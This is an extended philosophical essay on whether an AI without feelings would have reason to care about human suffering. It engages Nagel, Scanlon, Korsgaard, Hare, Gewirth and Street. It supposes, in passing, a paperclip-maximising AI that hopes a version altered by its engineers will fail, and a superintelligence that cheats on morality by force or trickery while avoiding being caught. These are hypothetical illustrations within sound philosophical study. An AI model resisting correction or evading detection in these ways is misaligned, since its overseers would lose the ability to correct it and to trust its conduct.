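An AI that feels nothing can't make this observation, because it has no pain to attend to. Nagel also starts from his own suffering when he explains how we learn that other people's matters. In *Mind and Cosmos*, he says that he can come to see this by generalising from the evident badness of his own. In the 1979 lectures, he concedes that someone with only a completely detached picture of the world could not tell whether anything in it had value. He thinks we can tell because we also know how things appear to individuals with particular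 points of view, including ourselves. The AI would have plenty of reports of how things appear to other people, but it would have to decide whether to believe them without ever having had an experience that seemed bad to it.

### Climbing Kilimanjaro

Carlson's objection would count against hedonists as much as desire theorists. But Nagel denies that satisfying people's desires has any agent-neutral value as such, which is a problem for desire theorists in particular.

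Thomas Nagel's example in 1979 was someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist. By 1986 he had added someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro. The climber has a reason to train, save up and get to the top, and it may be stronger than any reason she has to get rid of a headache. But other people have little or no reason to care whether she reaches the top, while everyone has some reason to want her headache to stop.

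Nagel says that a value can depend on a desire in two ways:

- It is good, and everyone has a reason to want it, that a person who desires something should have it.
- If a person desires something, then having it is good for that person and gives *that person* a reason to pursue it.

Nagel thinks that the desire for relief from a headache gives everyone a reason, while the desire to play the piano gives a reason only to the person who has it. He stresses that the dividing line is rough, but desires that simply come over us tend to be of the first kind, and desires that we adopt tend to be of the second. Nobody decides to want a burn to stop hurting, whereas a pianist's ambition grows out of her own choices and history, and only someone who shares that ambition can see the reasons it gives her as reasons. Similarly, Nagel doesn't think people who want to run twenty-six miles without stopping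 are irrational, but their reasons belong to a system of values that is completely alien to him, and he hopes it will stay that way.

He grants that it matters a little, impersonally, whether people achieve their ambitions, but only because success is pleasant and failure is painful. If the pianist has no chance of ever playing all the Beethoven sonatas by heart, it would be better if she didn't want to. He also thinks everyone has reason to care about other people's health, food, liberty and opportunities, because these are good for people whatever their ambitions are.

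The optimist therefore can't simply borrow Nagel's argument about the burned patient. Nagel believes the woman's migraine gives everyone a reason, but only because of how awful it is. He also thinks she wants it to stop because it is bad, not the other way round. If he is right about both pain and projects, an AI could discover everything that anyone wants and still have no reason to help, unless it also knew which frustrations hurt.

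Nagel's case against desires is weaker than his case for pain. Teaching notes for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* point out that everyone seems to value getting to do what they want, and not exactly by choice. Both facts would normally suggest to Nagel that doing so has agent-neutral value. He denies this because he also considers whether a value concerns what a life is like from the inside. The pleasure of success and the frustration of failure do, but success itself may not. The notes suggest that he needs a separate argument against the value of satisfying preferences, and doubt that he supplies one. The pleasure of success is also a strange thing to offer the climber in place of success, since she wants to get to the top. If that matters so much to her, people who care about her, such as her friends, should surely care about it too. But this doesn't show that the AI should, because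 the argument was meant to establish whether the AI has any reason to care about her.

Hill (1991), in *Pains and projects*, also challenges Nagel's contrast between other people's pain and their projects. As Hill describes Nagel's view, it is irrational to leave another person's pain unrelieved without some reason not to help, but not irrational to ignore their projects. Hill finds this plausible in Nagel's own examples but doubts that it is true in general.

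There are good grounds for doubt, because much suffering, unlike the pain of a burn, depends on what a person has chosen or pursued. A widower's grief depends on a marriage he chose, and a novelist's despair over her lost manuscript depends on the novel. Nagel limits his claim about pain to kinds that don't depend on activities or desires that need justifying. He does count the pain of a frustrated ambition, but as a rather weak reason compared with the ambition itself. It would be odd for an AI to have a strong reason to treat the novelist's headache but only a weak one to rescue her manuscript from a fire, when she would put up with a hundred headaches to save it. But such examples may show either that projects matter more to outsiders than Nagel allows, or only that despair over them does.

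### A monument to a god

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, describes a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Yet his claim on other people for help with the monument is weaker than his claim for help in getting enough to eat. A neighbour could much more reasonably refuse him stone for the monument than bread.

An AI that inferred his desires from his behaviour would get this wrong. It would see him trade his dinner for stone day after day and correctly conclude that he wants the monument more than the food. If a stronger desire always gave everyone else a stronger reason to help, the AI should bring him more stone.

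Scanlon calls a standard for comparing people's claims subjective if it rests only on their own preferences, and objective otherwise. He argues that subjective standards often conflict with our judgements about which claims are urgent, and that in practice we seem to use objective ones. But he admits that the reasons for using objective standards look inconclusive and may be circular. A defender of preferences could reply that we are being paternalistic, because the man who would go hungry for his monument has thought about his life and decided what matters in it, and his neighbours are overruling him. This reply is stronger when we are advising the man than when he wants our help. He is entitled to go hungry for the monument, but it doesn't follow that others should give up as much for it as they would to feed him.

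The example doesn't show that a desire gives outsiders no reason at all. The optimist could say that the desire for the monument gives the neighbours a weak reason, hunger a strong one, and agony a very strong one. But then something besides the strength of the desire must explain the difference, and an AI that knew only how much people want things would not know what that was.

In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) argues that part of the explanation is moral. When people argue about what they owe one another, they don't usually measure how well someone's life is going by that person's own standards. John Rawls's theory of justice compares people's income, liberties and opportunities, and Amartya Sen's compares what people are able to do and be. Two people can be equal by either measure although one of them is much happier and more successful. Scanlon thinks such measures depend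 on ideas about what we can claim from others. If so, an AI would need a view about which desires other people have to take into account before it could use a neutral list of everyone's desires to work out what it has reason to do.

Scanlon also believes that a desire hardly ever gives a reason, even to the person who has it. The man presumably thinks his reason for building the monument is that his god deserves one, not that he wants to build it. If you asked the woman with the migraine why she was taking tablets, she would probably say that her head hurts. If her desire doesn't give her a reason, it can hardly give one to everybody else.

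### A statue on campus

Korsgaard reads Nagel as asking how far a person's authority extends. If every desire gave everyone a reason, each of us could create a value for the whole human race just by wanting something. Suppose Korsgaard wants a statue of herself to stand on her university's campus after her death, when she won't be there to enjoy it. It seems absurd that everyone should have a reason to put up the statue, because there is no obvious reason why she should decide what the campus ought to look like. But she does seem to be the right person to decide whether her own inner states are good or bad, since it is hard to think who else would be. On this reading, people can confer impersonal value on their own experiences, and on the conditions that determine what living their lives is like, but not on things completely outside them.

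The optimist could therefore improve the fourth step by claiming that only frustrated desires about one's own experience give everyone a reason. The woman's wish to be rid of her migraine would count, but her wish for a statue would not. The AI could also ignore the takeover plans of a company like Samsung, which presumably has no experiences for its desires to be about.

The restriction also avoids a kind of unfairness. Scanlon imagines admiring a woman he has no connection with and wanting her to succeed in her struggles, but he denies that her fate makes his own life better or worse. If desires like his gave everyone an extra reason, a popular patient would have a stronger claim to treatment than a lonely patient with the same illness, just because more people wanted the popular one to recover. Counting only what each patient wants for their own experience gives the two equal claims.

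At first sight, the AI still wouldn't have to feel anything. It would need to know what each desire is about, but it could think of the migraine as whatever state the woman is trying to end when she draws the curtains. It is hard to explain, though, why desires about experience should have this special authority.

Nagel gives the simplest explanation, which is that what an experience is like matters in itself, and the person having it can best judge whether it is awful. But then the awfulness gives everyone the reason, and the woman's desire is only evidence of it. The optimist would be back to claiming that suffering is bad because of how it feels, which the desire view was supposed to avoid.

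The optimist could say instead that the explanation is authority. I have authority over my own mind, whether or not I feel what is in it, just as I have authority over how my bedroom is decorated. But suppose a robot has no experiences and wants a certain number in its memory to remain even. The number is as much an inner state of the robot as the migraine is of the woman. If the robot's desire gives everyone a reason to protect the number, then a programmer could impose duties on all of us by writing a few lines of code, which would be strange. If it doesn't, the obvious difference is that the woman can feel her migraine and the robot can't feel its number.

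Authority also seems unable to explain why anyone has a reason to help the woman with the migraine, who needs more than to be left alone. Because my bedroom is mine, you shouldn't paint it yellow against my wishes, but you have no reason to paint it yellow if I would like you to.

Even as a rule of thumb, the restriction doesn't capture what Nagel had in mind. The climber could say that she really wants the experience of standing on top of Kilimanjaro. Her desire would then be about her own experience, but other people would have no more reason than before to get her up the mountain. The restriction also leaves out some desires that do seem to give other people a reason to act. Most people don't want strangers to handle their bodies while they are unconscious, even if they would never find out. That desire isn't about an experience, yet it seems to give everyone a reason to leave them alone.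 A defender of the restriction could answer that this is a matter of rights, and that rights are separate from our reasons to relieve suffering.

The optimist could deal with the climber's case by counting only unchosen desires to be rid of experiences that are bad enough. An AI might be able to apply that rule very accurately, using the kinds of evidence that doctors and animal researchers use. But "bad enough" can't just mean "strongly unwanted", because the example of the man with the monument showed that the strength of a desire doesn't settle how urgent it is. If the phrase means "bad enough to feel", an AI that feels nothing is following a rule whose point it can't appreciate.

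### Reasons that people share

Korsgaard's view gives the optimist a way to argue without relying on feelings or accepting the restriction. She thinks Nagel was wrong to divide values into those that matter to everyone and those that matter only to one person. In her view, reasons arise between people. A value begins as one person's own and becomes a reason for others because of their attitude towards that person.

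She first argues that ambitions are less private than they look. Suppose she wants to write a book on Kant's ethics good enough to be required reading in every ethics class. She thinks that *someone* should write such a book, and she wants to be that someone. Nobody should require the book just because she wants them to. Only her wish to be the author is personal, and it isn't a reason in its own right. If it were, she would have a reason to stop a rival from finishing first, and she thinks nobody believes that she has one. She suspects that wanting the statue is such stupid vanity that it wouldn't give even the person who wants it a reason.

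The mountaineer can explain her ambition without believing that the mountain needs climbing. She can tell you about the views, the struggle with the elements and the overcoming of fear, and you can understand why a human being would care about them. Korsgaard thinks you should be willing to help because you respect her, not because you have checked that her goal is worthwhile. If she is nearby and needs help at once, her ambition gives you a reason to act. So Korsgaard accepts far more desires as reasons for others to act than Nagel does, and none of them has to be about an experience.

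Her view is a problem for anyone who hopes that an AI will set out to reduce the world's suffering. She doesn't believe that reasons can be added up across people. Your happiness is good for you and mine is good for me, but the sum isn't good for anyone, so she denies that the sum itself has value. Presumably the same is true of misery. An AI that agreed with her would respond to particular people but wouldn't aim to reduce the total amount of suffering.

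Animals are a further difficulty for the paper, which traces all value to the status of humanity. Its central example is a conversation in which a victim complains and the other person has to answer. A rat that flees from carbon dioxide can't ask the experimenter how he would like to be treated that way. Korsgaard notes that Nagel's view avoids this problem, because if pain is bad in itself, an animal's pain must be bad in the same way as ours.

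Korsgaard's argument also seems unlikely to bind an AI. When the victim asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", the other person must either stop or give up his own claim not to be used. Korsgaard thinks he can't give it up, because nobody can consent to being a mere means to someone else's ends. This is plausible for people, but engineers build AI systems as tools. An AI with no wishes about its own treatment could truthfully answer that it wouldn't mind, so the victim's question would give it no reason to stop.

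Korsgaard acknowledges a related gap in a note. Her argument explains what follows if you recognise someone as a person, but not why you must. A superintelligence would know that the woman with the migraine is a person in the sense that she reasons, makes plans and objects to being used. But recognition, for Korsgaard, also requires accepting that the woman can make claims on you, and an AI could know everything about her psychology without accepting that.

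Korsgaard also argues, more ambitiously, that nobody can have reasons of any sort without being open to the reasons of others. She says that to have a reason is to have a claim on someone or to acknowledge theirs, even if that someone is only yourself at another time. An AI with a ten-year plan to make paperclips might count as making a claim on its later self to carry the plan out, but it could do this without making a claim on anyone else. Korsgaard thinks that getting people to stop by asking them is very different from getting them to stop by force or trickery. A system that bargains with people, makes promises and complains when others break theirs might already be in the sort of relationship she describes. A system powerful enough to get whatever it wanted by force or trickery would never need to enter such a relationship.

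## Can logic take an agent from knowing another's desire to sharing it?

On Korsgaard's view, an AI could know everything about the woman with the migraine and still not accept that she can make claims on it. R. M. Hare thought that knowledge and concern were much harder to separate. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argues that you can't fully know what another person wants without coming to want the same thing to happen if you were that person. If you then ask what you morally ought to do, and answer rationally, you will choose whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. Hare claims to derive this from facts about preferences and the logic of words like "I" and "ought", without assuming that suffering is bad. If he is right, there is strong reason for optimism about a superintelligence, since it would presumably be good at both facts and logic.

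### In someone else's shoes

According to Hare, moral judgements are prescriptions, meaning they tell people what to do instead of describing facts. They are also universalizable. If you judge that you ought to do something in one situation, you must make the same judgement about every situation exactly like it, including imaginary ones where the people swap places.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* illustrates this with an example from one of Hare's earlier books. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to send debtors to prison. B can simply decide to have A locked up. But if B says that he *ought* to do it, he commits himself to a principle by which C ought to have B locked up, which B is unlikely to want. Hare thought the argument worked even if B had no debts, because B would still have to prescribe that he himself be locked up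 if he were ever in A's position.

At that stage, Hare admitted that a fanatic could escape the argument. Someone who was sure that debtors deserved to suffer might be willing to suffer himself if he were a debtor. *Moral Thinking* tries to prevent this by making the fanatic weigh his ideal against everyone else's preferences at their full strength. It relies on a principle that Allan Gibbard later called Conditional Reflection: if you fully know what you would prefer in a hypothetical case, you must now have an equally strong preference, in the same direction, about that case.

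Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, works through the argument with an example. Suppose you are a lecturer who has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, without fixing a time, and you learn that they are already waiting. You would much rather cycle to the office than drive, but cycling takes longer and the students dislike waiting. Your preference for cycling has a strength of +4, John's preference against it −3, and Mary's −2. (Hare assumes that we can compare the strengths of different people's preferences, which we can't do from their choices alone.) A preference utilitarian, who thinks we should satisfy preferences as much as possible overall, would add these up to get −1 and conclude that you should drive.

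Hare thinks you can reach the same answer by imagining yourself in each student's place. This means taking on John's character, beliefs and desires as well as his seat in the corridor, so it doesn't matter that you enjoy a quiet wait. In John's place you would have a preference of −3 about the lecturer's cycling. By Conditional Reflection, you now have a preference of −3 about the case in which you are John, and likewise one of −2 about the case in which you are Mary. Hare says you should treat the conflict between these preferences and your original one like any other conflict between your own desires. For example, if moving your bicycle is a nuisance but having nowhere to park your car would be worse, you move the bicycle. Here, the two preferences against cycling together outweigh the one in favour, so you drive.

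Hare believed that Conditional Reflection follows from the meaning of "I". To call someone "I", even in imagination, is partly to take their side. If you picture somebody being mistreated and then suppose that the victim is you, you can't remain neutral about it. The word also implies nothing about what sort of thing you are, so an AI couldn't object that it will never be a woman with a migraine. Hare thought he could consider situations in which he was a stove or a tree, though he saw no point in doing so, because he wouldn't care what happened to him then.

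### Preferences that never meet

G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson noticed a gap in this argument, which Rabinowicz calls the No-Conflict Problem. When you decide whether to move your own bicycle, both of your desires are about the same situation. As the lecturer, you have three preferences about different situations: the actual one, one in which you are John, and one in which you are Mary. If you cycle today, you satisfy your preference about the actual situation and frustrate neither of the others, since you are not John or Mary, so you have no conflicting preferences to weigh.

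An AI could exploit the same gap. It might sincerely want relief in the imaginary case where it is the woman with the migraine, yet not care at all about her actual migraine. Its new preference would be about a case that never arises, so the AI would never have to act on it.

Universalizability might fill the gap, because a moral judgement has to give the same instruction for all three situations. You can't make such a judgement while you favour cycling in the actual situation and oppose it in the others. The difficulty is getting from preferences of +4, −3 and −2 to a single preference covering all three.

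#### Extending one preference to every case

Hare's own method is to take one of your preferences, extend it to the other situations, and check whether it outweighs the opposing preference in each. If only John is waiting, you extend your +4 to the case in which you are John, where it outweighs his −3, as utilitarians think it should. If both students are waiting, your +4 outweighs John's −3 in his case and Mary's −2 in hers. The students' preferences are never added together, so you end up cycling even though the total is −1. With enough people, this method could justify something terrible. If one man's desire for a quiet road had strength 4, it could justify closing the road to a thousand drivers whose desires to use it each had strength 3.

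#### Pretending not to know who you are

Persson suggests that you pretend not to know which of the three situations is actual. If each is equally likely, the expected value of cycling is (4 − 3 − 2)/3 = −1/3, so you take the car. John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi had made this kind of "veil of ignorance" famous. But Hare wanted to base morality on reasoning from all the relevant facts, and behind the veil you ignore one of them, which is who you are. Rabinowicz's objection is "pretence in, pretence out", meaning that if you only pretend to accept the premises, you won't really accept the conclusion. An AI could easily calculate what it would choose behind the veil and then return to its own goal, such as making paperclips.

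#### Changing your preferences as little as possible

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a solution that requires no pretence. When you learn that one of your beliefs is false, you normally change your other beliefs only as much as you have to. They suggest treating preferences in the same way. You need one strength, x, that applies to all three situations, and you should choose the x that is closest to the preferences you started with. If you measure closeness by ordinary Euclidean distance, you have to make this as small as possible:

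√[(4 − x)² + (−3 − x)² + (−2 − x)²]

The answer is always the average of the original preferences, here −1/3. You take the car, as the utilitarian recommends.

Another way to measure distance, called "city-block" distance, adds up the sizes of the changes without squaring them. With three people, it is smallest when x equals the middle preference, however strongly the other two people feel. A different measure counts only the largest change. The table shows the value of x that minimizes each measure in the original example, and in a variation where the students hardly mind waiting.

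| | Strengths +4, −3, −2 | Strengths +4, −1, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian total | −1: drive | +2: cycle |
| Euclidean distance | −1/3: drive | +2/3: cycle |
| City-block distance | −2: drive | −1: drive |
| Largest change only | +1/2: cycle | +3/2: cycle |

Only Euclidean distance agrees with the utilitarian in both cases. City-block distance works like a majority vote. All three measures treat the lecturer and the students impartially, so we can't use impartiality to choose between them. Rabinowicz is puzzled that the Euclidean measure gives the utilitarian answer, and he admits he can't explain it. The measure squares the changes, so large ones get extra weight. This looks like a concern for fairness, but utilitarians don't care how fairly satisfaction is distributed.

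Rabinowicz also doubts whether we should change our preferences as little as possible. If you give up more beliefs than you need to, you lose things you took to be true. Changing a preference takes effort, but it isn't clear what else you lose, and an AI able to rewrite its own preferences might not have even that reason to keep the changes small. He also questions Hare's assumption that accepting a prescription is simply having a preference. Michael Bratman has argued that intentions and desires are different states of mind, and accepting a prescription might be different from both.

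#### Turning every preference into a moral consideration

Daniel Elstein suggested to Rabinowicz that you could extend all three preferences at once. Each becomes a *pro tanto* judgement that there is some reason for or against an action, and that reason keeps its weight even when others defeat it. Every situation then includes one consideration for cycling, of strength 4, and two against it, of strengths 3 and 2. These conflict, and their net strength is −1.

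This is closer to what Hare had in mind, since you do end up weighing conflicting preferences of your own. But Rabinowicz doesn't know what justifies extending each preference. The fact that you are looking for one final judgement that covers every situation doesn't explain why your fondness for cycling in the sun should first become a moral consideration in favour of cycling when you are John.

The optimist may not need to choose between these repairs. Most of them imply that an AI should relieve the migraine if it can do so while giving up almost nothing it wants. But if it wanted its paperclips strongly enough, even a faultless version of Hare's argument would imply that it should keep making them. And each repair gives the AI a reason to combine its preferences only if it is trying to reach a moral judgement.

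### Seeing the same situation from somewhere else

Zeno Vendler's proposal would make the repairs unnecessary. He holds that when you imagine being John, you are still thinking about the same situation, with the actual lecturer and students, but from John's point of view. On this account, "I" is an empty frame of consciousness that any set of experiences could fill, not something that could move into John's body. Your preferences as lecturer, as John and as Mary would all be about the same situation, and they would conflict whether or not you were interested in morality.

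Rabinowicz finds this attractive but thinks it creates a worse problem. You side with the preferences you would have in other circumstances because you care about what happens to you and what might happen to you. But the self you care about is a particular person. If imagining being John only means filling an empty frame with his experiences, you aren't imagining anything that happens to that person, so your self-concern gives you no reason to adopt John's preferences. Hare therefore seems to face a problem either way. If the imagined situation is different from the actual one, your preferences about it don't conflict with your preference for cycling. If it is the same situation, you have no reason to acquire those preferences.

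An unconscious AI would be even less able to use Vendler's method, because it has no frame of consciousness to fill. It could describe the situation from the woman's point of view, as a novelist might, but it couldn't imagine her experiences in the way the method requires.

### Sadists and staples

Conditional Reflection has problems even when the imagined situation is clearly different from the actual one. Rabinowicz points out that he would want to hurt people if he had a sadist's character, but knowing this doesn't make him want that desire to be satisfied in the case where he is a sadist. He thinks the principle needs to be qualified, and that it may be a requirement of rationality for people who are well integrated and confident in their preferences, rather than a truth about the word "I".

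The sadist is a difficult case for the optimist. An AI that followed the principle without qualification would adopt the sadist's preference as well as his victim's, and would favor the victim only if the victim's preference was stronger. To exclude the sadist's preference, somebody would have to decide which preferences are too corrupt to count.

Suppose that decision is up to the AI. An AI that wants only paperclips learns that its engineers may alter it to want only staples. It knows exactly what it would prefer after the change. But it now wants paperclips to be made even if it is altered, so it hopes the altered machine will fail. It regards its possible love of staples much as Rabinowicz regards his possible sadism. By the same standard, it can dismiss the woman's wish to be rid of her migraine as the preference of a creature that doesn't value paperclips. If the AI has to use a better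 standard than its own, Hare's argument can't supply one, because it was meant to work without any prior view about which desires are good.

People might accept Conditional Reflection because violating it leaves them open to exploitation. Bas van Fraassen proved something like this about belief. If you know what you would believe in a certain situation, but don't now hold the corresponding belief about that situation, a bookmaker can sell you a set of bets on which you are bound to lose. A similar result about preferences would give any sensible AI a motive to obey the principle. But the bookmaker's scheme works only if you think the situation has some chance of arising. The probability that the AI will find itself in exactly the woman's position, with her body, memories and headache, is zero, so nobody can exploit it for having the wrong preferences about that position.

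The principle is plausible for human beings mainly because they care about what happens to them. An AI might value its own survival only as a means to its goals, as a taxi driver might value a car. It would then have no concern for itself to extend to imaginary cases. Engineers might be able to make an AI care about what happens to it, but Hare's argument would then depend on how they had built it, as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

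#### What does it take to know a preference fully?

Conditional Reflection applies only to someone who *fully* knows what they would prefer, and Hare sets a high standard for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry quotes him as saying that if you don't feel a preference as intensely as the other person does, you haven't fully represented their situation to yourself. He also thought you can't know what someone's suffering will be like for them unless you know what it is like to suffer in that way.

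If so, an AI that feels nothing can never fully know the woman's preference, so Conditional Reflection requires nothing of the AI, even if the principle is true. The desire view was supposed to avoid this problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have many preferences they don't feel, and that Hare sometimes treats what people choose as evidence of what they prefer. He could have allowed that we can know a preference without feeling it, but that makes it harder to believe that knowing a preference means sharing it. An AI can predict how often a hospital patient will press a button for painkillers without wanting her to have any. Hare's claim seems convincing if "knowing" her preference means vividly imagining her pain, since few people can do that and stay indifferent, but much less convincing if it means being able to predict what she will do.

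Hare writes as if suffering were a kind of preference. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, calls this a category mistake, because suffering is a kind of *frustration* of preferences. He also mentions a possible argument that you don't fully understand what it is like to have a preference until you have imagined what it is like to have it frustrated. An AI has goals and can fail to achieve them, so it might have some basis for understanding frustration. But if it feels nothing when it fails, it would be like someone who had lost many games of chess and never minded.

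### Declining to moralise

Even if all these problems have solutions, Hare's argument applies only to someone who makes moral judgements, and he acknowledges that nobody has to. An amoralist can avoid words like "ought", or use them only to say that nothing is morally required. B in the debtors example could send A to prison without claiming that this is right, so universalizability would not constrain him.

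An AI that has learned from human writing will probably use moral words constantly, but this may not commit it to anything. Hare recognised that people sometimes use such words to report what their society's moral standards require, which he called the "inverted commas" sense. An anthropologist can say that a guest ought to bring a gift without caring whether anyone does. An AI could use every moral word this way and never make a moral judgement of its own.

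Hare did not think that logic could rule out amoralism, so he tried to show that being an amoralist was imprudent. Lebon explains why this is difficult in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, a thesis on Hare's book. From a selfish point of view, the best arrangement is for everyone else to be moral while you do as you like. It is worse if everyone is moral, including you, and worst of all if nobody is. So unless your behaviour makes others behave badly too, you seem to do best by cheating.

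Hare replies that human beings can't cheat only when it benefits them. We can't calculate the gains and losses from every action, and we would often be wrong if we tried. We have to rely on settled habits of character, so our choice is between being generally moral and being generally selfish. Hare thinks that if we were bringing up a child and cared only about the child's own interests, we would still teach ordinary moral principles, because crime doesn't benefit the person who commits it and people who don't love others find it harder to live happily among them. It would also be hard to give a child a character that was moral only when others would approve.

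Lebon is not convinced, because utilitarian morality requires much more than the kind of decency that benefits the agent. We would teach the child not to become a criminal, and to be loyal to friends and family. But we wouldn't teach the child to risk death for a stranger, and the safest policy in many societies has been to treat your own group well and outsiders badly. He also mentions self-employed people who understate their earnings to the tax office. They stand to gain a lot, are unlikely to get caught, and their friends may not disapprove.

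The argument from prudence gets weaker as an agent becomes more capable. Hare concedes that an all-knowing and all-powerful "arch-demon" would pick and choose when to be moral. A superintelligence wouldn't be all-knowing, but it could calculate the effects of many more of its actions than we can of ours, and it might be very hard to catch misbehaving. It might also have no need to live happily among human beings. An AI of roughly human ability would have better reasons to behave morally while it depended on people's goodwill.

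#### A more modest version

Daskal (2019) defends a restricted version of Hare's argument in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* (*Utilitas*). He thinks the original has an important flaw, but that the restricted version still puts significant limits on the moral judgements people can make. It doesn't establish utilitarianism by itself, but he thinks it could contribute to a larger argument that does.

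He is ambivalent about whether Conditional Reflection holds for preferences, and is more interested in what people are inclined to prescribe when they are well informed about values. Some people were brought up to think that they hardly matter, and anyone who imagines being in their place may have to give their interests more weight than those people do. This would probably help with the sadist too, who might stop wanting to hurt people if he properly appreciated what his victims are worth. But an AI would need a view about what people are worth before it could do this, and Hare had hoped to use only facts and logic. The restricted argument also wouldn't limit an AI that made no moral judgements.

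### Gewirth's argument from having a purpose

In *Reason and Morality*, Alan Gewirth tried to show that every agent must accept morality. His argument starts from the fact that agents act for purposes, and it might suit an AI better than Hare's does. The AI would only have to be trying to do something, such as make paperclips. It wouldn't have to imagine being anyone else or care about itself for its own sake.

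Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, summarise the main steps, which each agent is supposed to go through from its own point of view:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose that I have chosen.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least for me.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
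4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, and other people ought not to interfere.
6. The same reasoning is open to every agent with purposes, so every such agent has this right.

Gewirth called the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency, and held that any agent who rejects it contradicts itself. The paperclip machine considers paperclips worth making. It can't make any if people switch it off or lock it up, so it must object to both. By Gewirth's argument, it then has to claim a right to be left alone and grant the woman with the migraine the same right. In 2014, András Kornai proposed using the principle to make advanced AI safe. He argued that an AI that recognised itself and humans as agents with purposes would have to respect human rights or contradict itself.

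#### Checking the argument by computer

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller translated the argument into formal logic and checked it with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. A standard laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. But the argument didn't go through as Gewirth had stated it, and they had to add or amend three premises:

- If something is necessarily good for an agent, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.
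- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. (This strengthens the familiar principle that "ought" implies "can".)
- Something is impossible in the actual circumstances if, and only if, someone is interfering with it.

Given these premises, my freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me, so they ought to be the case. They therefore ought to be possible, and since they are possible only if nobody interferes, nobody ought to interfere. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a right to something as an obligation that nobody interferes with it, so I have a right to my freedom and well-being. The proof assumes nothing about me except that I am an agent with purposes, so the conclusion holds for all such agents.

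They also used a program to check that their premises are consistent, and it built a tiny model of them with one individual and two possible worlds. Gewirth had said that the move from "I" to everyone needed only logic and no extra moral principle. They confirmed this, provided that a sentence counts as logically valid when it is true for every speaker who might utter it, as "I am here now" is.

None of this shows that the premises are true. The premise about interference, for example, works in both directions, so if an avalanche has made a climber's well-being impossible, somebody must be interfering with it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose the argument to demonstrate their method and say they are not trying to defend Gewirth. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which describes the wider project, calls the issues the computer exposed minor, though Gewirth's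 critics would disagree about at least one of them.

#### From "I must claim" to "others have a right"

The standard objection is to the fifth step. If I need freedom for everything I do, I must want other people not to interfere, and I would be foolish not to resist them if they did. This gives me a reason to resist interference, but it doesn't follow that they have any reason to leave me alone. A chess player needs to keep her king safe, whatever her strategy, but this gives her opponent no reason not to attack it. She can recognise that he needs to protect his own king just as much and still attack it without contradicting herself.

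Universalizing doesn't take an agent from knowing another's desire to sharing it. If I must insist on my freedom because I am an agent, then every agent must insist on theirs. But it doesn't follow that every agent must respect everyone else's freedom. A paperclip machine could accept the first claim while rejecting the second. It would expect the woman to defend her freedom and well-being, and would plan accordingly.

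Gewirth's defenders can reply that an agent who says "I must have my freedom" can't consistently add "and others may take it away". But the chess player can say both "I must keep my king safe" and "my opponent may attack it". She means that she needs a safe king to win and that her opponent is free to attack it. The two statements would conflict only if her need already placed a demand on him, which is what Gewirth has to prove.

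In the formal version, the disagreement is over the first added premise, that if something is necessarily good *for an agent*, then it ought to be the case. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe this as an obligation from the agent's own perspective, but the "ought" in their formula isn't relative to the agent. The premise thus moves from an agent-relative good to an agent-neutral obligation. The fourth step of the optimist's reply requires the same move. The proof assumes this move, so an AI could reject it without contradicting itself.

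Gewirth distinguishes obligations that are about other people but addressed to nobody in particular from obligations that tell a specific agent what to do. The right in the formal proof is of the first kind, so it does not tell the AI what to do. An AI could agree that nobody ought to interfere with the woman, in the sense that it would be better if nobody did, and still ask why it should refrain itself.

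Even if Gewirth were right, his principle would be a poor guide to reducing suffering. It protects only agents who act on purposes they have chosen, which newborn babies presumably don't. The right that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define is also only a right against interference. An AI that only respected this right would let the woman take her tablets, but it would have no duty to fetch more if she ran out.

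## Would an AI that knew suffering frustrates desires be moved by it?

Hare and Gewirth hoped that logic could lead an agent from knowing about other people's desires to respecting them. If their arguments fail, the knowledge alone might still be enough. An AI that fully understood what is bad about the woman's migraine might be unable to remain indifferent to it. How plausible this is depends on what exactly the AI has understood.

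### Three things to know about a migraine

The AI might know that the migraine frustrates the woman's desire for it to stop, that the migraine is bad for her, and that everyone, including the AI, has a reason to stop it.

An AI could discover that the migraine frustrates her desire in roughly the way it discovers that she prefers tea to coffee, since both are facts of psychology. To conclude that the migraine is bad for her, it would also have to know that the desire view is true, which it could not learn just by observing how people behave, no matter how long it watched.

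Some realists, whom Street (2006) calls value naturalists in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, think this gap is smaller than it looks. They hold that goodness and badness are identical with natural properties, or made up of them, much as water is H2O. If being bad for someone simply is frustrating their desires, an AI that detects the frustration has detected the badness. But it might not know this, just as a chemist could detect H2O without knowing that people call it water.

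Even if the AI knows that the migraine is bad for her, it doesn't follow that everyone has a reason to stop it, as the trouble with Nagel's arguments showed. So the desire view makes it much easier for the AI to discover that her desire is frustrated, but does little to help it discover that everyone has a reason to stop the migraine, which the convergence argument requires.

### Street's dilemma about pain

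Sharon Street doubts that there are moral truths of the kind realists hope to discover. She defines realism as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, in which she includes desires and gut reactions as well as considered judgements.

Street's main argument is about evolution. A creature that saw danger as a reason to go ahead would run off cliffs, and one that saw kinship as a reason to attack would kill its own young. Our ancestors had to value their lives and their children to leave descendants, whether or not these things had any value. If evolution had no connection with the independent truths about value, it would be a remarkable coincidence if we believed them. A realist could reply that evolution gave us an ability to detect these truths, but Street thinks this is bad science, because we can explain why our ancestors cared for their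 children without supposing that they had noticed a fact about what children are worth.

An AI that learned about ethics from human writing would inherit human conclusions. If it agreed with us that agony is bad, its agreement would be much weaker evidence for that view than an extraterrestrial's would be.

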